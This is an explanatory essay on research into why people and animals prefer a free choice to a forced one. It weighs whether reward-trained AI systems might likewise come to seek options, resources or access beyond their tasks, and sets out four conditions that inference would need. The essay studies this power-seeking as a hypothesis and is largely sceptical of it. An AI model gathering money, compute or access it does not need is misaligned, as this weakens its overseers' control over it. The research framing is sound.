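# What human and animal option-seeking implies for the motivations of trained AI systems

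## The inference from brains to trained AI, and the four conditions it needs

Option-seeking is acting to gain or keep available choices, whether or not the agent will ever use them. Munuera, Ribes Agost and colleagues (2023) gave 58 people a long series of trials. At the start of each trial, people decided whether to pick one of two pictures themselves or let the computer impose a third. The better of the two free pictures was as likely to pay off as the imposed one, so choosing could not raise their expected winnings, but they still took the free choice in 64% of trials.

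In a free-choice trial the subject picks among available actions, while a forced-choice trial allows only one. The free-choice premium is the extra value a subject places on a free choice over a forced one with the same best payoff. People, rats, pigeons and monkeys all show this premium.

Brains learn partly from reward, and they came to value choice. Developers also use reward to train many AI systems, so those systems may come to value choice too and hold on to money, computing power or access that their tasks don't require.

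The analogy between brains and trained AI is so far incomplete. Brains that learn from reward also need sleep, but nobody expects a chess program trained on reward to need it. The preference for choice would carry over to AI only if it comes from learning, and from a part of learning that AI training shares with brains.

A different argument reaches a similar conclusion without mentioning brains. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* describes it, roughly, as the claim that a wide variety of agents will find power useful for the goals they already have and will pursue it for that reason. The inference from brains has a stronger conclusion, that an agent will want options even when none of its goals need them.

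### Means and ends

Something has instrumental value if it helps to get something else. It has intrinsic value to an agent that values it for its own sake, which the agent shows by pursuing it even when it brings nothing further. Either kind of value can turn into the other. In *Utilitarianism* (1863), the philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the example of money. He wrote that money is worth only what it will buy, yet many people come to want it for itself, and the desire to have it can keep growing while the desires it was meant to serve fall away. He thought power and fame work similarly.

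You often can't tell from behaviour alone whether someone wants a resource for its uses or for its own sake. Two neighbours might each keep far more money in the bank than they spend, one because they expect their roof to fail and the other just because they like having the money. Both drive old cars and turn down holidays, and someone who watched them for a year would see no difference.

Suppose an insurer then offered to pay every bill the two would ever face, for free. The neighbour who likes having money would still have a reason to save, but the neighbour with the bad roof would not. Even this test can mislead, because the neighbour with the bad roof might keep saving out of distrust of the insurer or out of habit. Mill noted that people continue from habit with things they no longer desire. So in a good test, the option must bring nothing further, the subject must know that, and habit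 must not explain the behaviour.

Choice experiments face the same problem, because choosing can satisfy curiosity, allow exploration or relieve boredom. Munuera and colleagues reasoned that a preference for choosing that came from these uses should fade once there was nothing left to find out. In one block of their trials, one of the two free-choice pictures always gave a reward and the other never did, while the imposed picture always gave a reward. Choosing could not improve the outcome and could lead to a mistake, but the preference did not fade.

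People disagree about whether the distinction between intrinsic and instrumental power-seeking matters for AI. *Intrinsic Power-Seeking* proposes that AI agents trained end to end might prefer power intrinsically, in addition to any instrumental drives they pick up. One reply was that this still looks instrumental, because gaining power works so often that the agent relies on it too much. The reply has a point about the word "intrinsic", but in practice the agent's behaviour when power is useless to it matters more. A well-calibrated instrumental agent stops gathering power in that situation, while an agent with an intrinsic preference or an overgrown habit continues. The habit should be easier to train away than the preference, though, which is one reason to ask what the agent does when gathering power has a downside.

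### Learning from reward

A reward function is the rule that assigns a learner its reward. In animals the genome sets this rule (food counts as good, injury as bad), and in AI systems the developers set it. The learner keeps a value estimate, which is a running prediction of the reward that will follow a state or an action. When the reward arrives, the learner learns from the prediction error, which is the reward received minus the reward predicted.

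The simplest version of the rule is

V ← V + α(r − V)

where V is the value estimate, r is the reward, and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far each error moves the estimate. Suppose a monkey sees a light and then gets 10 drops of juice. It starts with no expectation (V = 0), and α is 0.5.

| Trial | Prediction V | Reward r | Error r − V | New V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
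| 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 10 | 2.5 | 8.75 |

The amount of juice stays the same, but the error halves each time. After n trials the estimate is 10 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ), which approaches 10. If the experimenter withholds the juice on trial 4, the error is −8.75 and the estimate drops to about 4.4. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* (Schultz, 2024) describes the same loop, in which an error updates the prediction, the new prediction determines the size of the next error, and learning stops when no errors are left.

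*A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) traces rules of this kind to findings from animal experiments, such as blocking, which Leon Kamin first demonstrated in rats. If a rat has already learned that one cue predicts an outcome, and the experimenter then adds a second cue alongside it, the rat learns little about the second cue. The rat already expected the outcome, so there was no prediction error to learn from.

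In the 1980s the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto extended the rule so that an event could gain value from what follows it. In their method, temporal difference learning, the error is r + γV(next) − V(now), where γ is a discount slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a tone that brings no juice comes before a light worth 8.75. With γ at 0.9, the error at the tone is 0.9 × 8.75, or about 7.9, and the tone's value rises from 0 to about 3.9. A screen that offers a choice could gain value in the same way if rewards tend to follow it.

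But this rule doesn't by itself explain the free-choice premium. If the free screen and the forced screen lead to equally good outcomes, and the subject reliably takes the better picture, the rule ends up giving both screens the same value, so it predicts indifference. To produce a premium, either the reward function must add a small reward for choosing, or the learning process must bias its value estimates in favour of chosen actions. Much of the question about AI is which of these happened in animals and whether AI training has an equivalent.

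The last piece is the policy, the learned rule an agent uses to pick its actions. A simple policy usually picks the action with the higher value estimate. Other methods adjust the policy directly, making an action more likely when a better-than-expected reward follows it.

### What dopamine neurons signal

Dopamine is a chemical messenger between neurons. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported that many dopamine neurons in the midbrains of macaques behaved much like the error term in temporal difference learning. These neurons fired more when an unexpected reward or a reward-predicting cue appeared, less when an expected reward failed to arrive, and at their usual rate when a reward came as predicted. According to Dudhabhate and Costa, they made up 55 to 80% of the dopamine neurons recorded in those experiments.

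Later experiments tested whether the signal causes learning. One group used light to stimulate dopamine neurons in rats during a blocking experiment, at the point where the rats would normally have learned nothing about the added cue. The rats learned about it, as the theory predicts if dopamine carries the error.

The signal also tracks how much a reward is worth to the animal, which can differ from its physical amount. Schultz describes monkeys that were indifferent between a safe amount of juice and a gamble with a smaller average payout, and their dopamine neurons responded similarly to both. So the act of choosing could also count as a reward in this system. Ly, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Reward-Based Framework of Perceived Control*, review studies in which the prospect of a choice raised activity in brain regions that process reward, and suggest that dopamine signals may reinforce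 a preference for control. The results of those studies would look much the same whether people learned the preference or were born with it.

The reward prediction error theory is also being challenged. According to Dudhabhate and Costa, dopamine neurons that project to different regions behave differently, dopamine supports some learning in which no reward is present, and the field may be about to revise the theory heavily or drop it. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* reports a second dopamine signal in mice, in a different part of the striatum, which strengthens associations through repetition regardless of how good the outcome was. An animal could therefore, in principle, keep taking the free option partly because it has taken it before, without valuing it more. The claim that brains learn from reward prediction errors is a reasonable first approximation,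 and any comparison with AI that relies on it is limited by its accuracy.

### How developers train AI systems

Some AI systems learn much as the monkey does in the example above. Programmers have used temporal difference learning to train programs to master level at backgammon and chess. Programs that learn this way often start with almost no knowledge of their task, keep explicit value estimates, and improve by trial and error.

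The language models behind today's chatbots come out of a longer process. In pretraining, developers train a model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. The model is not yet acting in order to get a reward. In post-training, developers adjust the pretrained model with feedback and reward. (The boundary is not perfectly sharp: Liu and Yang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models*, cover uses of reinforcement learning in pretraining as well.)

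*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes the reinforcement learning part as a loop. The model receives a prompt and produces answers, each answer gets a score, and the training algorithm changes the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score can come from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct, or from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their judgments. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) treats the language model in this setup as the agent and the reward model as its environment.

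The quantity that this training maximises, as Clay and colleagues write it, is the average over prompts and answers of

r/c − D(π, π_ref)

Here r is the score, c is a scaling constant, π is the model's current policy and π_ref is its policy at the start of post-training. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and it measures how far π has moved from π_ref. Training rewards high scores and penalizes movement away from the starting policy.

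The resemblance to an animal is real. In both cases a single number arrives after the behaviour, and the behaviour that came before a high number becomes more likely. There are several differences, though:

- The model starts with a great deal of knowledge that it absorbed from human writing, and the training objective holds it close to that starting point.
- The score usually covers a whole answer, which can run to thousands of small actions, while an animal gets many separate rewards as it goes along.
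- No value estimate appears in the objective. Some training algorithms keep one on the side, to judge whether an answer did better than expected, but the policy can be trained without one.
- Developers usually fix the model's parameters before release, whereas an animal goes on learning from reward all its life.

The first difference probably matters most. Clay and colleagues tried to teach several models to produce one exact sentence, a film line about a box of chocolates, rewarding them only when they got it right. A model that already had about a 3.5% chance of producing the line learned it, after roughly 40 training steps with no progress. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never did, because it almost never produced the line and so there was nothing to reinforce. Clay and colleagues report that when the reward gives credit for getting closer, post-training can teach behaviour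 that the original model had almost no chance of producing. These tasks are deliberately simple and full-scale post-training is much messier, but the results suggest a worry for the inference. A language model that shows a taste for options may have picked it up from text written by people who have it themselves, with reward only strengthening it. In that case, the model's taste would tell us little about whether learning from reward creates one.

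### The four conditions

The inference from brains to trained AI holds only if all of the following are true.

1. The preference is intrinsic. If animals want choices only because choices tend to pay, then an AI system with the same disposition would seek options where they help and leave them alone elsewhere. That could still cause trouble, but it is the instrumental argument and doesn't need evidence from brains.
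2. Learning produced it. Munuera and colleagues suggest that choice may have gained intrinsic value because it was advantageous in the environment where the learning system evolved. If so, the genome may have written a reward for choosing directly into the reward function, and an AI system would have nothing equivalent unless a developer put it there. One could reply that training an AI system is more like evolution than like one animal's lifetime, in which case an evolved preference would be some evidence after all.
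3. AI training shares its cause. Suppose learning did produce the preference, through some quirk in how brains update their estimates. The inference then needs the same quirk, or something with the same effect, in the algorithms that developers use. A game program that keeps value estimates is a better candidate than a language model whose policy developers adjust directly.
4. The preference survives its own cost. Keeping options open takes time, money or missed reward, and a learner that pays for useless options scores lower than one that doesn't. In a second experiment by Munuera and colleagues, people became indifferent between free and forced trials once the imposed picture paid about 17% more, so the human premium has a price. If training charges more than that price, it may remove the habit.

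The inference needs all four conditions to hold, so moderate doubts about each one add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each condition had a 70% chance of holding and they were independent, the chance that all four hold would be 0.7⁴, or about 24%. The 70% figure is only illustrative, and the conditions are surely not independent, but all four are still less likely to hold together than the least likely one is to hold alone.

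The same four questions apply to every case, from pigeons to language models, though most cases bear on only one or two. A failure on one weakens the inference but does not prove that trained AI won't seek options. If pigeons turned out to be born preferring free choice, for example, their preference would not come from learning from reward, and they would no longer be a reason to expect it in trained AI. An AI system could still come to seek options because they are useful for its tasks, because it learned to from human writing, or because its developers rewarded exploration.

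## Pigeons, monkeys and people that prefer a free choice to a forced one

Psychologists have used behavioural tests on animals since at least 1970 to study whether the preference for choice is intrinsic. That year, Voss and Homzie let rats pick between two paths in a maze, one direct and one with a choice of routes, which both led to the same outcome. The rats took the path with the choice, as Perdue, Evans and colleagues recount in *Do monkeys choose to choose?* (2014).

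But a path with several routes also has more to look at and explore, so a rat that liked novelty and didn't care about choosing would take it too. In most later experiments, researchers try to remove these extras and see whether a preference for choice remains.

### Pigeons with extra green keys

Catania (1975), in *Freedom and knowledge*, found that pigeons preferred free choices to forced ones and informative signals to uninformative ones. The second preference made the first hard to interpret, because a panel that offers more choice may also carry more information. Catania and Sagvolden (1980), in *Preference for Free Choice Over Forced Choice in Pigeons*, designed panels that matched in the information they carried.

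Each pigeon worked in a chamber with six pecking keys, two low down and four above them. At first only the two lower keys, both white, did anything. Pecking one led to a free choice on the upper keys, and pecking the other led to a forced choice. The wait for either was unpredictable, so it made sense for a bird to keep pecking both. The share of its pecks that went to each white key showed how much it wanted what came next.

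The four upper keys then lit up green or red. A green key gave food for the first peck after a fixed time, and a red key never gave any. The free-choice side had three green keys and one red, so the bird had three ways to get the same food, while the forced-choice side had one green key and three red. Both sides had four lit keys in two colours, with one key that differed from the rest, so they matched in the number and variety of lights and the information they carried.

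The birds might still have preferred whichever side got them pecking faster. To check this, Catania and Sagvolden moved the odd key around in one version and, in another, fixed it at positions where the birds had pecked especially fast or slowly. The pigeons preferred the free choice throughout, and the size of the preference did not vary systematically with how fast they pecked.

Catania and Sagvolden thought the preference could be either learned or evolved. A bird may learn that the key it feels like pecking is more often available when the choice is free. If the odd key changes position at random, a favoured key works three times in four on the free side and only once in four on the forced side. This learning explanation makes it harder to call the preference intrinsic, because the free side had some use even though it gave no extra food. It more often let a bird peck where it wanted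 to.

In later experiments with birds, other features of the keys could disturb the preference:

- **Size.** Two keys also make a bigger target than one. Cerutti and Catania (1997), in *Pigeons' preference for free choice*, varied the number and the size of the keys separately. Pigeons usually preferred a medium key to a small one, and they usually took one medium key over two smaller ones.
- **Novelty.** Ono (2004), in *Effects of Experience on Preference Between Forced and Free Choice*, found that pigeons quickly shifted towards whichever arrangement they had not met recently.
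- **Position.** *The freedom to choose may be an artifact of a preference* (2026) tests whether pigeons just like a key in a particular place. This is close to Catania and Sagvolden's learning explanation, because a panel with more live keys more often includes the favourite one.

Goldsmith's *Choosing to Choose* (2013) found that hens also preferred two keys to one. She then changed the first stage of the task, partly to make the hens reach the two panels equally often. In two further experiments, she could not reproduce a preference as strong as the original. Birds do seem to prefer a free choice, but the preference is weak enough for a slightly better key to cancel it.

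### Pigeons that chose not to choose

Hayes, Kapust and colleagues (1981), in *Escape from Freedom*, found the opposite preference, for a forced choice over a free one. One side of their apparatus offered pigeons a choice between a short period of food right away and four seconds of food after a delay. The other side offered only the delayed food. When Hayes and colleagues cut the immediate food to a quarter of a second, the pigeons began to take the delayed food on both sides. They now ate the same amount on either side, but they strongly preferred the side that offered no choice.

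The birds avoided having the immediate-food key next to the better option. Hayes and colleagues checked several other explanations. The birds got the same amount of food on both sides, and they did not avoid the immediate-food key when it appeared outside a choice, or panels with several keys in general.

In Catania and Sagvolden's pigeon experiment, the extra keys were exactly as good as the first one, so a bird could not go wrong by using them. In the experiment by Hayes and colleagues, the extra option was a small, immediate reward, and a bird that took it lost a bigger one. Resisting it may have taken effort, or the birds may have learned that they sometimes failed to resist. Either way, an animal that valued options simply for being options should have liked this one too, or at least not gone out of its way to avoid it.

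Some evidence from monkeys fits this. Perdue and colleagues describe a 1999 experiment by Suzuki in which long-tailed macaques chose the free option more often as the number of attractive alternatives in it increased. So the macaques also responded to how good the options were.

### Monkeys that picked the order of their tasks

Perdue and colleagues tried to isolate the act of choosing in six capuchins and five rhesus monkeys. The monkeys already knew four simple computer tasks, such as steering a cursor into a moving circle or finding the picture that matched a sample. Each task had four trials, and each correct trial earned a food pellet, so a monkey could earn up to 16 pellets in a round of all four tasks.

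A round began with two icons. One opened a menu from which the monkey picked the order of the four tasks, and the other left the order to the computer. The monkey had to do all four tasks in either case, for about the same food.

In the first version, the computer copied the order the monkey had most recently picked, so the monkey presumably got an order it liked but didn't get to choose it. The capuchins picked the choice icon 53.5% of the time and the rhesus monkeys 51.9%, and no individual monkey differed reliably from chance. Perdue and colleagues wondered whether the monkeys had had too little practice with each pair of icons, so they had five monkeys continue with a single pair for between 431 and 585 rounds. These monkeys also showed no preference, with the capuchins picking the choice icon 52.4% of the time and the rhesus monkeys 47.2%.

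Perdue and colleagues then made the difference easier to notice by having the computer order the tasks at random. All the monkeys preferred the choice icon once they had enough experience with both icons. Some also preferred it to a copied order, though less strongly.

The result with random orders doesn't separate a preference for choosing from a preference for a particular order. Four tasks can come in 24 orders, so a monkey with one favourite order would get it about 4% of the time from the computer and every time from the menu. The copied order is a better test, and there the monkeys showed no preference at first, though some eventually showed a weaker one. Perdue and colleagues conclude that monkeys prefer to choose when all else is equal, but the data fit equally well with monkeys that learned in the random-order rounds that choosing was useful and then kept doing it.

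### People who choose when choosing pays nothing

In an experiment by Munuera and colleagues, 58 people took the free choice in 64% of trials. The task was designed to separate several explanations for this preference. Each block of trials used new pictures and began with training, in which people went through equal numbers of free and forced trials, usually 48 of each, and had no say in which came next. They could decide between free and forced only after training.

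Most participants did three blocks. In one, both free pictures and the imposed picture had a 50% chance of paying off, and people took the free choice 65% of the time. In another, the better free picture and the imposed picture had a 75% chance and the worse free picture had a 25% chance, and people took the free choice 62% of the time. In the third, the better free picture and the imposed picture always paid off and the worse free picture never did, and people took the free choice 66% of the time.

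These results weaken several rival explanations:

- **Curiosity and exploration.** By the test phase people had little left to find out, since they already picked the better picture reliably. They still preferred the free choice from the first test trials, and in the blocks with chances of 0.75 and 1 the preference stayed level to the end. In the 0.5 block it started lower and then rose, which is the opposite of curiosity wearing off.
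- **Revaluing what one has chosen.** After people pick between two things they like about equally, they tend to raise their opinion of the one they picked. That would make free choices look better in hindsight. But the effect seems to need a close call, and there is nothing close about a picture that always pays and one that never does. The preference was 66% in that block.
- **Misjudging the rewards.** With sure outcomes, there is no luck for a learner to mistake for value. In that block people won on 98.9% of their free trials, because they occasionally picked the wrong picture, and on 100% of their forced ones.

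People in this experiment may still have preferred the free choice because they like having variety available, even if they never use it. The free option included a second picture, although it was a losing one. In a later experiment, Munuera and colleagues had the computer pick at random between two pictures on forced trials. The forced option now had at least as much variety as the free one, but people still took the free choice 69% of the time.

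### What people give up in order to choose

In a second experiment, Munuera and colleagues kept the two free pictures at a 0.75 and a 0.25 chance of reward. They raised the imposed picture's chance from 0.75 to 0.85 and then to 0.95, so at those two higher levels choosing freely meant accepting a lower chance of reward. A new group of 36 people took the free choice in 68%, 49% and 39% of trials at the three levels, respectively.

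At 0.95, each free choice gave up at least 0.2 of a reward on average, about a fifth of what the forced option paid. Yet 32 of the 36 people still took the free choice some of the time. Some of that is probably noise, since people rarely pick the better of two options every time. But noise alone would push the rate towards 50%, not above it, so it can't explain why people took the free choice 68% of the time when the payoffs were equal.

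Munuera and colleagues estimate that the group as a whole was indifferent between the free and forced choices when the imposed picture had a 0.88 chance of reward. That is about 17% higher than 0.75, which is where the 17% figure comes from. When asked, people judged the pictures' odds fairly accurately and did not overrate the free ones, so misjudged odds do not explain the preference. To justify the free choice at equal payoffs, they would have had to believe that the worse free picture was rewarded at least 75% of the time, and their average estimate was 35%.

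A major weakness of the 17% figure is that the rewards were euro symbols on a screen, which did not add up to money. Participants received a fixed 30 euros, plus 10 more if they did the task correctly. Munuera and colleagues expect that a large enough direct payment for each success would remove the preference for most people. People might therefore give up less for a free choice if the rewards were real money.

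In *The intrinsic value of choice*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017) asked 50 participants to pick the better of two shapes, with £10 of real money at stake each time. The outcomes were random, and participants had 120 trials to learn that they could expect to be right no more than half the time. They could then hand each pick to a computer advisor with a stated success rate and fee. A free advisor that was right 80% of the time was worth £8 per pick on average, compared with the £5 participants could expect on their own.

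The advisor was the better option on half the trials, but people used it on only about 29%. They chose for themselves on 47% of the trials where they should have used the advisor, and used the advisor on only 5% of the trials where they should have chosen for themselves. Carelessness would have produced both errors at more similar rates. On average, an advisor had to be worth £8.15 before people were as likely to use it as not.

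Overconfidence accounts for part of that gap, because people estimated their own success rate at about 57%. After correcting for this, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues still found a premium of £2.50, and in matching trials where people tried to avoid losing £10, the premium was £3.53. Exploration doesn't explain the premium, since participants saw no outcomes during this part and could learn nothing by choosing. Distrust of the advisors might explain some of it, as might dislike of fees, because keeping the pick was free and handing it over often cost money.

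Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also argue that people knew they were giving up money. People's estimates of how well they had delegated were accurate on average. Across individuals, though, estimates and actual performance had a correlation of only about 0.3 to 0.4, so many people probably had just a rough idea.

In an experiment by Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), people could bet on their own answers to quiz questions or on a partner's. Given what they believed about their own chances, they should have bet on themselves 56% of the time, but they did so 65% of the time. This cost them between 8% and 15% of their expected earnings.

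### Choices that change the outcome

If people want choices because they want control, they should care less about a choice that doesn't affect the outcome. Mistry and Liljeholm (2016), in *Instrumental Divergence and the Value of Control*, put 24 students in an imaginary casino with four slot machines, which gave out coloured tokens worth fictional money. Before each round of six plays, a student picked a room with two of the machines in it. In some rooms the two machines were identical. For example, both gave green tokens 70% of the time and red ones 30%. In mixed rooms, one machine gave green 70% of the time and red 30%, while the other gave blue 70% and red 30%. The student's choice of machine affected the chances of getting each colour only in mixed rooms.

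Mistry and Liljeholm measure this with instrumental divergence, which is how much the outcome probabilities differ between the available actions. It is zero for two identical machines and 0.7 bits in a mixed room. There, 70% of tokens are green or blue, and each of these gives one bit of information because it could only have come from one of the machines. The other 30% are red and could have come from either, so they add nothing.

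When all the rooms paid the same on average, students clearly preferred the mixed ones. Mistry and Liljeholm also ran a version with 24 new students in which a computer sometimes played the machines in turn. Students no longer preferred a mixed room if the computer was playing in it, so they didn't just want more colours. They also cared more about playing for themselves when the machines differed.

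But this preference could earn students money, because the token values changed every few rounds, always after the student had committed to a room. If green became worth $2, blue $1 and red $3, the green-and-red machine would pay $2.30 on average and the blue-and-red machine $1.60. A student in a mixed room could switch to the better machine, but a student with two blue-and-red machines could not. Someone who cared only about money would therefore want the mixed room as insurance. Mistry and Liljeholm acknowledge that the preference might have shrunk or disappeared if the values had stayed fixed.

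In Munuera and colleagues' third experiment, choosing could not increase the reward, because every picture gave a reward 75% of the time. The computer also swapped the picture a person had picked for the other one on 0%, 15% or 30% of trials, depending on the block. The swaps lowered the preference for the free choice by only 2.4 and 5.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

The more swaps there were, the less often people went back to the free choice after a forced trial, but after a free trial they took another free choice as often as before. After a swap, people also tended to pick the same picture again, whether or not the trial had paid off. Munuera and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to hold on to control. They argue that it is not plain habit, because people ignored the outcome only after a swap. But that argument doesn't explain people's steady return to the free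 option, some of which could well be habit.

Mistry and Liljeholm's students wanted choices that made a difference, while Munuera and colleagues' participants wanted to choose even when it didn't affect what they won. This may be because the experiments compared different things. Students who played for themselves in a room with identical machines could still pick which one to press, but they could see that both did the same thing. Munuera and colleagues' participants got different pictures for different picks, at least most of the time, so they had some control over what they saw, though none over what they won.

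### People who would rather not choose

The averages hide people who go the other way. In Munuera and colleagues' first experiment, 41 of the 58 people preferred the free choice overall, which leaves 17 who did not. To see why people differed, Munuera and colleagues fitted learning models to each person's decisions. In a simplified version of the model that worked best for the more cautious people, the value of the free option is

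V(free) = β × best + (1 − β) × worst + b

Here best and worst are the chances of reward for the two free pictures, and b is a bonus for having chosen. The weight β lies between 0 and 1 and is lower for people who worry about the worst outcome. The forced option is worth its own chance of reward. As a made-up example, a person might have β = 0.8 and b = 0.1.

| Best and worst free picture | V(free) | V(forced) | What the person does |
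|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.50 | prefers the free choice |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | is indifferent |
| 1 and 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 | avoids the free choice |

Sixteen of the 58 people best fitted a cautious pattern, in which a person likes choosing but likes it less as the possible mistake gets worse. Their preference for the free choice fell as the gap between the two pictures grew, while everyone else's rose. The two trends cancelled out, so the group average looked flat at around 64%. The cautious people rarely or never picked the worse picture, so they were avoiding a mistake they hardly ever made. They resemble the pigeons that avoided a panel with a tempting option they no longer took.

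The bonus was still needed to explain the behaviour of 14 of the 16 cautious people, and of 33 of the 41 people who preferred the free choice overall. It also fitted better than a fixed bias towards the free option, which suggests that choosing changed how much people valued the outcomes. But Munuera and colleagues point out that learning unequally from good and bad outcomes can mimic a bonus, so a good fit doesn't show that people's brains contain one.

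Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026), in *Choosing (not) to choose*, measured these differences in 1,422 people from around the world. Each person first made ten decisions between pairs of lotteries, which let the researchers find two lotteries that the person liked equally. The person then said, in effect, how much they would pay to pick between those two themselves instead of having someone else pick. A negative answer meant that they would pay to have someone else do it. Because the person liked both lotteries equally, picking between them had no practical benefit.

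On average people would pay 5% of the value at stake to pick for themselves. The average covers three quite different groups:

| Group | Share of people | What they would pay, as a share of the lottery's expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted to choose | 53.8% | 14% to keep the choice |
| Indifferent | 19.1% | nothing |
| Wanted not to choose | 27.1% | 9% to hand it over |

People may not have been quite indifferent between the lotteries, in which case choosing had some practical value. To address this, Freundt and colleagues looked separately at the 49% of people whose decisions had been highly consistent and whose point of indifference they knew precisely. The average payment in this group was 5.6%, while the remaining practical benefit of choosing was worth less than 1%.

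In another version, people who didn't choose had a coin toss decide for them instead of another person. The average payment fell by half but stayed above zero, and 46.7% of people would still pay to choose. So a good part of what people pay for in the main experiment seems to be keeping another person from deciding for them. Someone who pays to avoid a stranger's decision but accepts a coin toss cares about who has power over them, and not much about having options.

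In this experiment, the amount people would pay to choose was unrelated to their answers on standard questionnaires about how much control they feel they have. Their preference for choosing is therefore not just a sign of a generally controlling or confident personality. Freundt and colleagues also caution that this preference may depend heavily on context, and that lotteries are only one kind of choice.

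### How strong and how intrinsic the preference is

Estimates of how strongly people prefer a free choice range from about 5% of the stakes to about half, if one compares the £2.50 that people gave up with the £5 they could expect on their own. The larger estimates have more alternative explanations. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues' participants may have disliked fees or distrusted the advisor, and Munuera and colleagues' participants gave up symbols instead of money. Freundt and colleagues controlled more tightly for the practical value of choosing than the others and found the smallest average. The intrinsic part of the preference is probably closer to their 5% than to 17%, at least for choices between lotteries, and it is smaller still when no other person is involved.

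People's average preference for choosing is small, and not everyone shares it. Roughly a quarter of people in the largest experiment would pay to avoid choosing, and in the smaller one about the same share became less keen on choosing as the possible mistakes got worse. Pigeons switch from seeking a choice to avoiding it when one of the options is tempting but bad. None of this looks like a general preference for having options that every learner with a brain develops.

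Whether the preference is intrinsic depends on the species. In the best experiments on people, choosing brought no further benefit, and the subjects had reason to know this. Munuera and colleagues' participants had learned the odds, and Freundt and colleagues' participants had shown that they were indifferent between the lotteries. The pigeons did benefit from choosing, because it more often let them peck a key they liked. The monkeys showed no preference in the test that isolated choosing until they had done a version in which choosing was useful.

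No experiment on people rules out habit as the explanation, because none used subjects for whom choosing had never been useful. Adults have spent decades in a world where choosing for themselves usually works out better, and they may carry that rule into a laboratory where it doesn't hold. But a leftover habit would still keep people choosing where it brings them nothing, which is mainly what the first condition is about. On that reading, the condition holds for a little over half of people when choosing means giving up only a little. The evidence on pigeons and monkeys is too weak to say whether it holds for them.

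## A learning rule in the brain that inflates rewards from chosen actions

The ordinary prediction-error rule predicts no free-choice premium, so if learning produces the premium, the brain must depart from that rule somewhere. Cockburn, Collins and Frank (2014), in *A reinforcement learning mechanism responsible for the valuation of free choice*, proposed that when an action turns out better than expected, the brain learns more from it if the person chose the action than if someone else imposed it.

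### Two sets of characters with the same history

It is hard to show that choosing something makes people value it more, because people tend to choose what they already value. Niv, Langdon and Radulescu describe a subtler version of this problem in *A free-choice premium in the basal ganglia*. Having to choose between two things may make a person work out which is better, so a later preference for the chosen one could reflect a difference that already existed.

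Cockburn and colleagues got around this with a yoked design, in which one condition copies another trial by trial. According to a press release from Brown University, 80 people learned about Japanese characters, which served as arbitrary pictures. Each character had its own chance of winning a point, between 20% and 80%, and otherwise lost a point. On free trials, people chose between two characters from one set of six. On forced trials, they saw two characters from a second set of six and had to take the marked one. The forced trials replayed the free ones, so each free character had a matching forced character that the person had taken just as often, with the same wins and losses.

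In the test that followed, people saw pairs of characters and picked the one they thought more likely to win. A free character and its twin had identical records, so an unbiased learner would pick each about half the time. People tended to pick the free character over its twin for the three characters that won more often than they lost, but showed no preference between twins for the three that lost more often.

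The test asked people about odds, not which character they liked. So choosing seems to have changed what people learned about the characters, not just how they felt about them.

### Why a brain might amplify rewards from its own choices

Cockburn and colleagues started from a different problem, credit assignment, which is how a learner works out which of its actions caused a reward. Dopamine neurons signal widely across the striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps select actions, but most of the connections there played no part in the latest action. If someone presses a button while music is playing and then wins, the brain should strengthen the connections behind the button press and leave the others alone.

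Their proposed solution involves two neighbouring parts of the substantia nigra, a structure in the midbrain. One part normally suppresses actions. When the striatum's evidence for an action is strong enough, the suppression lifts and the action happens. In the model, the suppression also lifts from the dopamine neurons in the other part, so an unexpected reward that follows triggers a larger signal than usual. On a forced trial, the dopamine neurons stay suppressed and the person learns less from the same reward.

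This would help the brain learn about its own actions. The inflated value of chosen options is then what Cockburn and colleagues call a "byproduct" of credit assignment. Jeffrey Cockburn told Brown University that the team had not set out to explain why people favour their own choices, but expected the bias to emerge from the model. That makes their explanation somewhat more convincing than one built to fit the bias. But the experiment recorded choices and genes, not dopamine, so the proposed loop is still a hypothesis.

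### The long-run value of an option when gains count for more

The simplest way to write down such a bias is to give the learner two learning rates, a for wins and b for losses. Suppose an option pays 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A win raises the estimate V by a(1 − V), and a miss lowers it by bV. The estimate stops drifting when the average rise equals the average fall:

p × a(1 − V) = (1 − p) × bV

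Solving for V gives

V = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

If a and b are equal, V is p, the true chance of a win. Otherwise the bias multiplies the odds of winning by a/b. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, an option with odds of 4 to 1 seems to have odds of 12 to 1. V is the long-run average of the estimate, which still moves up and down from trial to trial.

| Chance of a win | Long-run estimate with a = 0.3, b = 0.1 | Overestimate |
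|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| 60% | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| 40% | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| 20% | 0.43 | 0.23 |

Suppose people learn this way on free trials and with equal rates on forced ones. The overestimate is then the premium for a free character over its forced twin. It is almost twice as large for the 20% option as for the 80% option. The good option is already close to the maximum, so its estimate has little room to rise. The poor option's rare wins come as big surprises, and the learner gives each of them triple weight. (In the experiment a loss cost a point, which doubles all the overestimates but leaves their order the same.)

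Cockburn and colleagues' participants showed the opposite pattern, with a premium for the good characters and none for the poor ones. So two learning rates on a single estimate can't be the whole explanation.

### Separate records for and against an action

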